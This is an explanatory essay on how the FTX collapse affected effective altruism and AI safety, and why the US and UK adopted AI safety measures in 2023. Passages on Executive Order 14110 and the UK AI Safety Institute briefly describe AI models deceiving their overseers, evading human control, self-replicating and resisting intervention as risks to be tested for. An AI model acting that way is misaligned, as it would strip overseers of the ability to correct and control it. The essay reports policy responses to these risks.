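# Why AI safety made policy gains in 2023, the year after the FTX collapse

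## FTX, effective altruism and AI safety before the collapse

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that held customers' deposits and let them trade ordinary money for digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, when it could not pay its customers back. Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. One of the EA causes he funded was AI safety, the research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. In the twelve months after the bankruptcy, the American and British governments took up several ideas that AI safety advocates had promoted, though observers in the first weeks had expected nearly the opposite.

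### From global poverty to AI

Effective altruism (EA) began with a concern for the global poor. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer published in The Standard in 2026 dates the organised movement to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. The movement then took up the welfare of factory-farmed animals, and later the prevention of global catastrophes.

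Effective altruism took up AI, along with other possible catastrophes, because of an argument about the number of people who may live in the future. Kahn (2022) explained in Fortune, in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, that MacAskill and Ord urged the movement to count the lives of future people as equal to the lives of people now alive. On this view, which philosophers call longtermism, preventing human extinction does more good than any other charity could, because far more people may live in the future than live today. If the future held a trillion people, a number used here only for illustration, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives in expectation (a trillion times one millionth). Someone who gives future people less weight, or who distrusts such tiny probabilities, can reject this ranking of causes and still worry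 about AI for the sake of people already born.

In the AI debate, "extinction risk" means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers instead use "existential risk", which also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Kahn's list of the existential risks that occupied effective altruists in 2022 includes pandemics, bioweapons, nuclear war, asteroids and AI that is not "aligned", meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Climate change ranked lower because they thought it unlikely to kill everyone.

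The rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also been discussing since the 2000s how a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity, and many people belonged to both their movement and effective altruism. By 2022, Kahn wrote, a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute were effective altruists or shared effective altruism's view of how much AI mattered.

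Researchers in "AI ethics" also worried about AI, but they studied harms that existing software was already causing, such as racist or sexist outputs. Kahn described their quarrel with AI safety as entrenched and bitter. Many of them thought the money spent on hypothetical machines should be spent elsewhere.

### The fraud and the movement

Bankman-Fried's career followed EA doctrine. In 2012, when he was a student at MIT, MacAskill took him to lunch and pitched him "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job and giving most of the pay away. Fortune (2022) reports that he was convinced, and that by his own account he later gave about half his salary from the trading firm Jane Street to animal-welfare groups and to organisations that built up EA. He then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and later FTX, which was valued at $32 billion by January 2022.

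FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda's wealth consisted largely of digital tokens that "no one wanted", as Air Mail's *Lies All the Way Down* (2023) put it. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which had to admit that it did not have all the money.

Sam Bankman-Fried's trial revealed what had happened to FTX customers' money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own assets, while he moved billions of dollars of them to Alameda. On his instructions, colleagues altered FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit. He spent the money on investments, political contributions and real estate, and on repaying Alameda's lenders. Prosecutors put the theft from customers at more than $8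 billion. A jury convicted him on seven counts in early November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years on 28 March 2024. *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years* (Blank and Hadley, 2024) reports both these dates and how quickly FTX collapsed.

The fraud at FTX counted against effective altruism partly because the philosophy could seem to justify it. If only the total amount of good matters, and money given well does enormous good, then gambling with other people's deposits can start to look defensible. Kahn reported that some people were asking whether Bankman-Fried had reasoned this way. MacAskill replied that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and he cited passages in which he and Ord had warned against doing harm now for the sake of good later. Kahn saw a weakness in this reply because part of the warning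 rested on the bad publicity that such harm would bring to the cause, which is a reason to avoid harm only if someone finds out.

The other answer was that the movement deferred to money, which could be true even if EA ideas did not cause anything. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* complained that the movement avoided any subject that might offend billionaires, above all economic inequality. The article recalls that Carla Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected months before the collapse that everyone now had to listen to Bankman-Fried because he had the money. The Washington Post made a similar charge in the headline of Tiku (2022), *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*.

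Neither answer affects whether advanced AI is dangerous. AI safety was vulnerable to the scandal because it shared people and a donor with effective altruism, the movement under criticism.

### How much FTX money went to AI

The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022) was the source of the most widely repeated figure, reporting that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million on what they saw as the dangers of AI. The newsletter The Batch repeated the figure in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* and specified that it covered money given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations.

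Most of the money was a single investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff had founded to build powerful AI models and study how to make them safe. Bankman-Fried led its $580 million funding round, when the company had 40 people, according to Private Equity Wire's *FTX CEO leads $580m Series B round in Anthropic*. The investment bought a stake in the company, so it was not a gift, and much of it paid for developing large models. Excluding Anthropic, the total was a little over $30 million for some 70 organisations, or around $400,000 each.

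The smaller sum came mostly through the FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried's foundation launched in February 2022 as a charitable fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its staff wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle manage $1 billion. By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI received 76 of them, more than any other area, but only $20 million, compared with $34 million for effective altruism itself and $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe.

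The fund also gave more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to hand out, and it typically approved or rejected their choices within 72 hours. Many of the resulting grants were tiny, such as the $3,000 to $20,000 that students received for a summer's research, mostly in AI safety. Larger AI grants included up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine-learning safety and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell. So by the autumn many people in a small field had taken FTX money, and some told reporters anonymously that they feared the bankruptcy court would demand it back.

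*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, estimates that the Future Fund made about $32 million in AI safety grants from February to August 2022, and says recipients had to return many of the later ones. One large recipient, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried in 2022 and published the extinction-risk statement in 2023. During Bankman-Fried's trial, Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new managers were looking at whether they could recover that money. *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, in Financial Advisor, reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that about $90 million the Future Fund had promised across all its causes would never arrive.

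Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, did not depend on FTX for its budget. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune with Facebook and the software company Asana. The LessWrong overview puts the foundation's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023 and about $336 million since 2017, a total that extends some way past 2022. It also counts about $30 million in 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development* reported that within days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy announced it might support organisations that FTX's failure had hurt.

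Critics tended not to distinguish between the two donors. The New Republic called EA "two rich people's vanity project", one of whom had probably just dropped out. The distinction mattered a great deal for AI safety, because the field lost its newest big donor but kept its established one. The larger loss was of future funding. Kahn noted that the FTX fund had promised to give away as much as $1 billion a year, much of it to this kind of work. No one had budgeted for that money, and it is hard to say how much of it AI safety would have received.

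### The lobbying was about pandemics

Bankman-Fried also made about $38 million in political donations in 2021 and 2022, most of it to Democrats and their allies, according to federal filings cited in Fox Business' *Here are the Dems who benefited from the left-wing PAC*. A Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2022) ranked him as the second-biggest Democratic donor of the midterm elections. The Intercept (2022) found that Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave $12 million to a committee that worked only to elect Republicans.

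Most of Bankman-Fried's own money went to Protect Our Future, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections) whose stated purpose was to elect "champions for pandemic prevention". It had raised $28 million by the end of June, $23 million of it from him, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). The committee spent $10.5 million on one candidate, Carrick Flynn, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn, who also named pandemic prevention as his first priority, lost with less than 19 per cent of the vote.

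Gabe Bankman-Fried, Sam's brother and a former congressional aide, directed Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for pandemic funding during the election campaigns. The American Prospect described a $30 billion proposal. In a Washington Post investigation, *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention*, Diamond found that the group had employed at least 26 lobbyists and spent over $1 million on lobbying in a year. The brothers met Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and Mitch McConnell, who led the Republicans in the Senate. Diamond put the total for pandemic prevention since October 2021, including research grants and campaign money, at $70 million or more. Some in Washington suspected that the real aim was favorable cryptocurrency regulation.

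AI hardly figures in any of this. Bankman-Fried said that advanced AI worried him, but he told interviewers that a virus deadlier than COVID-19 worried him more, and his political spending reflected that. The nearest thing to AI lobbying among the Future Fund's published examples is a $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, for a researcher and an assistant to work on both AI policy and high-skill immigration for three years. When FTX fell, most of the brothers' pandemic work stopped within a week, and politicians who had welcomed it kept their distance. FTX had done so little campaigning on AI that there was no comparable effort for them to disown.

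### What observers expected

Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn wrote that if EA fell into disrepute or collapsed, AI safety research "may well suffer with it". He thought that funding could fall sharply and that disillusionment with EA could keep talented students from entering the field. In December, The New York Times described the efforts FTX had funded as "reeling". The Batch wrote that some organisations might find support elsewhere, but many faced an uncertain future.

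Kahn and The Batch predicted trouble for research. They discussed grants, recruits and the risk of having to pay money back, but not what governments would do. Still, a field with less money and fewer newcomers, whose most famous patron was awaiting trial for fraud, could be expected to find officials harder to persuade, and its opponents could easily use the fraud case against it.

The policy record of 2023 shows no such setback. Within a year of the bankruptcy, the United States issued an executive order on AI, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and both countries announced plans for AI safety institutes. Nothing comparable had happened in the years when FTX's founder was rich and welcome in Washington. Why did the gains come after the scandal rather than before it? And did the scandal do AI safety no political harm, or did it do harm that was hidden by larger gains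 or appeared only later?

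## What governments adopted in 2023, and what they had adopted before

A policy gain is a government decision to adopt a measure or a description of risk that AI safety advocates had sought. In 2023, advocates got a reporting rule, two new public bodies, and official documents in which governments described AI as a possible source of catastrophe. Such descriptions require little of a government, but they can make it easier to ask for rules later.

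This section sorts these decisions by whether they legally bind companies or public agencies, whether they address extinction risk or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and whether AI safety advocates had asked for them. A measure without legal force can still be a gain, though a weaker one. A measure that no advocate wanted is not a gain under the definition, however much good it does. Even a measure that advocates wanted may have come about for other reasons, because governments often do what one group asks under the influence of another.

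The best-known list of requests from 2023 is in the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published in March. People remember it for demanding a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which no government imposed. The signatories also wanted governments to track highly capable AI systems and large concentrations of computing power, support watermarks for AI-generated material, build up auditing, and pay for technical safety research. Governments were much more willing to take up these smaller requests.

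### Before the bankruptcy

The UK government was using AI safety advocates' language well before 2023. Ministers wrote in the *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence is a loose name for a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. Ministers promised that the Office for AI, a policy unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across departments, including the government's technical expertise. They also promised to work with defence and national security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

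The strategy's footnotes list *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of intelligent machines, and a 2016 magazine article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". So AI safety writing had reached the people who drafted British policy more than a year before FTX failed, but it had little effect. The strategy has only a few paragraphs on long-term risk, with the rest covering growth, health, procurement and technical standards, and no budget or new body came with them.

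On regulation, ministers repeated their 2018 view that each sector's existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI, and they promised to test that view in a white paper in early 2022. They published it in March 2023. Viscount Camrose, a minister, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", though he insisted that its content had not, according to a UK Parliament transcript. If Camrose was right about the tone, British policy had hardly turned towards safety four months after FTX's bankruptcy, and the turn came between March and November.

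In the United States, the most ambitious earlier document was the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body Congress had authorised in defence legislation. The commissioners opened with a warning that the government was not organised or funded to win the technology contest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021). They grouped their recommendations, which had no legal force, under two headings, defending America and winning the competition, according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) had chapters on the risks of AI in warfare and on "justified confidence" in AI systems, but the commission's mandate was to speed up AI development for national defence,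 a different concern from whether the development itself might go fatally wrong.

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. Management Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* lists its five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human who can correct the system when it fails. Akin Gump's *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022) explains that they applied to automated systems that could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The Blueprint set out the programme of AI ethics, not AI safety. It was also only advice, since its disclaimer describes it as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy.

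Three days later the Commerce Department announced rules that did have legal force. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The department justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, not the danger that AI might escape control. At least one person close to AI safety had wanted similar controls. Carrick Flynn, the candidate whom Bankman-Fried's committee had backed in Oregon, had worked on AI policy before he ran for Congress, and in 2020 he co-wrote a paper that argued for controls on chipmaking equipment. But the government adopted the rules as a measure against China, so it is doubtful whether they count as AI safety policy.

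Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, was drafting a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI in general. NIST released the framework in January 2023, and it was voluntary, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

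When FTX collapsed, Britain had adopted the language of AI safety but no rules. The United States had binding rules on AI chips, but it had adopted them for reasons other than AI safety.

### What seven companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted the eight voluntary commitments in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find out what harm they could do. The testers were to check whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, help with cyberattacks, control physical equipment, or copy itself, and to look for bias and discrimination.

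The companies would also share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The other commitments, which had less to do with catastrophe, were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research bias and privacy, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

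Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore sign without retesting anything it was selling. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the commitments as non-binding, and they contained no penalty for breaking them. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

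Even the White House, which had secured the companies' voluntary commitments, wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

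### The one page that bound the companies

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidance, study problems or change how they used AI. One part also applied to private companies.

Biden first defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do:

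- make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- find and exploit software flaws for powerful cyberattacks;
- evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A developer could not get out of the definition by adding safeguards for users.

Biden then used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intention to. The company had to disclose its training activities and plans, who owned and held the model weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run for risks involving biological weapons,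 software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

Companies could not tell from the vague definition whether they had to report, so the order set provisional thresholds in computing power, which Commerce could later replace. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller biological model could help design a pathogen.

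Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had very fast connections between its machines and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer. The rule let officials see where someone could train a reportable model, even if the developer had not yet announced one. This closely matched the March letter, whose signatories had asked governments to track both powerful systems and the computing power behind them.

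The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks.

The reporting rule only required companies to inform the government. Companies did not need a licence, and officials gained no power to stop them from training or releasing a model. Biden could impose the rule without a vote in Congress, so a later president could remove it the same way.

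The rule was also a small part of Order 14110, which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. The reporting duty and its thresholds fit on one page. Safety and security was one of the order's eight principles, and the others concerned innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. That description fits the order as a whole, but the reporting duty is the exception, and it matters most for judging what AI safety gained.

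### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries included China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They traced the risks to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Chinese and American governments had thus both endorsed a text that used "alignment" in the sense it has in AI safety research.

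The governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the areas that worried them most, and gave another paragraph to fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. They did not use the word "extinction", which scientists and company heads had used in a public statement in May. They resolved to cooperate, to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. Each country remained free to decide whether and how to regulate AI.

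A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, rated the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, but noted that it did not mention AI takeover or human extinction, and hoped for enforceable treaties. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some people thought it too vague. Both reactions seem right. As a description of risk, the Declaration went well beyond the sentence Britain had written alone in 2021, because 27 other countries now shared the concern, but it did not constrain anyone's behaviour.

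Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the second day of the summit. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do its own research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

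Ministers wanted the tests to cover the help AI could give criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of control. Loss of control included the ability to deceive human operators, replicate without help and adapt when people try to intervene. The ministers also wrote that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with consequences that might be "catastrophic and permanent", a description that nearly matches the definition of existential risk.

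The institute had money but no powers. It started with the £100 million that the government had put into the taskforce, and ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued. They also stated that it was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It depended on companies for access. They had pledged early access to the taskforce, but ministers said only that they would seek the same for the institute. Ministers set it up inside their own science department without an Act of Parliament, so a later minister could close it or change its purpose without one. In January 2024 the research groups Demos and GovAI, in *UK AI Strategy* (2024), still described concrete domestic policies as Britain's next step.

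The American institute was smaller. The Commerce Department announced on 1 November that NIST would establish it, partly to carry out the work that order 14110 had given the department. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as evaluating the most advanced models, developing standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and working with its British counterpart. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy.

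Like the British institute, the American one came from an executive decision rather than its own statute, but Congress did fund it. It received $10 million for the 2024 financial year, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. That was less than a tenth of Britain's initial funding.

### The measures side by side

The table separates the reporting duty from the rest of order 14110, because the two parts give different answers to all three questions.

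| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Frontier AI or extinction risk? | Had AI safety advocates sought it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security commission report (2021) | No, advice only | Mostly competition and defence | No clear sign |
| UK National AI Strategy (September 2021) | No | Yes, in one short passage | Yes, as a description of risk |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | No | No, automated decisions about people | No, an AI ethics cause |
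| Chip export controls (October 2022) | Yes, exporters | Frontier hardware, for military reasons | A few had |
| NIST risk framework (drafts 2022, final January 2023) | No | AI in general | Not as a frontier measure |
| Company commitments (July 2023) | No | Yes, for future models | In part; they wanted rules |
| Order 14110, reporting duty (October 2023) | Yes, companies | Yes, including evasion of control | Yes |
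| Order 14110, the rest | Yes, federal agencies | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | No | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | Yes, as a description of risk |
| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | No | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, as public safety research |
| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | No | Yes, with other subjects | Yes, as public safety research |

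Governments agreed to learn more about frontier AI but not to restrain it. The reporting duty is the only measure with a clear yes in every column. Nearly everything else that advocates gained was research, testing or official statements.

### Would governments have done this anyway?

AI safety advocates may have asked for measures that governments were already going to adopt. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened the paper on the institute by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and any government that felt this way would probably have set up something in response. In *A New National Purpose*, the Tony Blair Institute, a political research organisation with no special tie to AI safety, also called for a national laboratory for the safe development of AI. NIST had started on its framework before ChatGPT existed, and Biden presented his order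 as building on that framework and on the Blueprint. Security officials already knew that biological weapons and cyberattacks were dangerous.

Executive Order 14110 did more than continue earlier American policy. The Blueprint, which the same administration had published only a year before, dealt with how systems already in use affected the people they judged. The order's reporting duty applied to models still in training, before they had any users, and depended on how much computing power went into them. A program that a landlord uses to screen tenants is exactly what the Blueprint was for, but it comes nowhere near the duty's threshold of 10^26 operations. A giant model that never left its developer's laboratory would fall under the duty, though little in the Blueprint would have applied to it. Biden's order also contains plenty about civil rights, as an extension of the Blueprint would,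 but merely extending the Blueprint would have given the administration no obvious reason to count operations.

This is stronger evidence for some provisions than for others. Security officials alone could have produced the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks. The clauses on models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves are much harder to explain that way, because AI safety had long focused on these risks and they do not follow from the Blueprint or the usual concerns of defence policy. Advocates may not have added these clauses directly. The order calls for test results on much the same dangers as the July commitments, and the companies that made those commitments employed many researchers who shared effective altruism's view of AI. The clauses may therefore have come through the companies, but the ideas behind them still came from AI safety.

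So the objection is strongest against the institutes and the existence of an order, either of which ChatGPT might have prompted without AI safety, and weakest against the content of the frontier provisions. Without AI safety, the United States would probably still have issued an order on AI in 2023, with a good deal about workers, privacy and discrimination, and perhaps something on biological weapons, but it is hard to see why the order would have mentioned models that escape human control.

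President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register 2025). His own order of June 2026 brought back some similar tasks but left oversight of frontier models voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. No federal law has yet replaced the promises companies made in July 2023. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests models before release, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

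## What would count as a political cost, and what the surveys show

A political cost of the FTX scandal means any access, support, money or policy that AI safety would have had if the scandal had not happened. The gains of 2023 do not settle whether there was such a cost, because AI safety could have gained a great deal that year and still gained less than it would have without the scandal. How 2023 compares with 2022 is a separate question.

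By this definition, bad press about EA, even months of it, is a political cost to AI safety only if an official, donor or ally behaves differently because of it. Similarly, losing a member of the movement is a political cost only if it affects AI policy. If a student stops giving to malaria charities, the movement has less money but AI policy is unaffected. If the same student would have become a Senate aide who worked on AI, policy loses something too, though not for several years.

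It is also a little unclear what would have happened without the fraud. FTX might have kept funding research, or it might still have failed. If it had kept funding research, the lost money is already a cost. It is harder to tell whether officials, or the people who could have introduced AI safety advocates to them, treated the field worse because of its link to Bankman-Fried.

### Four readings of the same year

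The simplest reading is that the FTX collapse had no political cost for AI safety. Officials who became interested in AI in 2023 either had not heard of EA or saw no reason to blame AI researchers for fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange. If that is right, groups with EA ties should have got as many meetings as equally expert groups without them, and it should be hard to find an official who turned someone away because of FTX.

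A political cost is masked if a larger gain from another cause hides it. The obvious candidate for that gain is the rise in attention to AI after ChatGPT. If this happened, EA-linked groups did well in 2023 but less well than comparable groups without EA ties, and the damage should be visible in fields that had no such rise in attention. The collapse of the Bankman-Fried brothers' campaign for pandemic prevention is weak evidence about AI. Pandemic prevention had the same donor and nothing like ChatGPT to draw attention to it, but the campaign ran out of money before anyone's opinion of it could matter much.

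The collapse may instead have damaged EA as a movement but not AI safety policy, which would make it a shifted cost. In that case, we would expect donors and recruits to have drifted away from EA while AI safety organisations kept growing, and people to have stopped using the EA name but continued the same work. A shifted cost can still affect policy eventually, because people who join a movement as students may be advising ministers five years later.

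Any delayed political damage would appear only when opponents used the scandal. They have little reason to bring up a donor's fraud while governments are only issuing declarations, but much more reason once a government proposes rules that would cost them money. The damage could therefore have come after 2023, as some later attacks on EA suggest.

More than one of these readings can be true, since only the reading that there was no political cost rules out the others. A scandal might lead to fewer meetings in 2023, do most of its harm to EA, and then be raised again in a later fight over a bill.

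### How a rise can hide a loss

An example with invented numbers shows why masking is hard to detect. Suppose that AI safety groups had 10 meetings with officials in the year before the collapse, and that growing attention to AI alone would have raised this to 100 the following year. The scandal prevents 30 of those meetings because some officials do not want to meet groups associated with Bankman-Fried. An observer who counts meetings sees a rise from 10 to 70 and wrongly concludes that the scandal did no harm.

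Counting meetings can't separate a rise in attention from a loss that partly offsets it. An increase from ten meetings to seventy could result from a tenfold rise in attention and a 30 per cent loss (10 × 10 × 0.7), or from a sevenfold rise in attention and no loss (10 × 7 × 1).

A comparison group might reveal the loss. Suppose the EA groups' meetings with officials rose from 10 to 70, but would have risen to 100 without the FTX collapse, a loss of 30 per cent. If meetings with AI researchers who had no EA ties rose from 10 to 100, the comparison would show the 30 missing meetings. But officials who avoided the EA groups might have met these researchers instead, raising the researchers' total to 130. An observer would then overestimate the loss at 46 per cent, since 70 is only 54 per cent of 130. And if the researchers asked for much the same policies, the EA groups would have lost meetings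 but AI safety as a whole would have lost nothing, because officials would have held 200 meetings either way.

Before attention to AI rose, a 30 per cent loss would have shown up as a drop in meetings, for example from 10 to 7. But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, which left almost no time to observe such a drop before attention rose.

What researchers did measure was EA's reputation, among the public, among students and among its own members.

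### Most people had no opinion to change

It is hard to find out how many people have heard of effective altruism. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that works closely with EA organisations, explains that people tend to claim more familiarity than they have. This is mostly because the words sound familiar, they are unsure, and they do not want to look ignorant, rather than because they are lying. In later polls the researchers added an invented phrase, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", and 8 per cent of Americans claimed to have heard of it. They also asked anyone who said they recognised effective altruism to explain it.

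These checks greatly lower the result. When the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in 2023, 22 per cent said they were familiar with EA. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) argues that this cannot be right. From a poll on 6 October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial was starting, Rethink's researchers estimated that 16 per cent of American adults would claim to know of EA, about 3 per cent had really heard of it, and about 1 per cent would pass a stricter test. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19 per cent had made the claim and 2.6 per cent had passed the checks. So the scandal had not made EA famous. It might have made EA slightly better known, but the poll could not show a modest change, since the margin of error on the 3 per cent runs from 1.7 to 4.4.

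The most reassuring summary of EA's reputation came in June 2023 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports student groups for the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West et al., 2023) drew on polls of the American public from before and after the collapse, and on later polls of better-educated and better-informed groups. About 99 per cent of people who knew of EA did not mention FTX. Their attitudes to EA were still positive, and perhaps more positive than before.

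The exception was the small number of people who knew of both EA and FTX. Their attitudes to EA were on average 1.5 standard deviations lower (d = −1.5) than those of people who knew only of EA. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap this large would put the average person who knew of both below about 93 per cent of those who knew only of EA. The estimate is very uncertain because so few people knew of both, and the true gap could be much smaller. The gap also does not prove that FTX changed anyone's mind. People who knew of both may follow technology news more closely than others, and some may have disliked EA all along.

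Rethink's researchers found similar results among students, whom they surveyed on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023. Most had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, directly or indirectly, when asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. West first reported the number as 18 and corrected it after a reader queried the percentage, because five of those students had not encountered EA.

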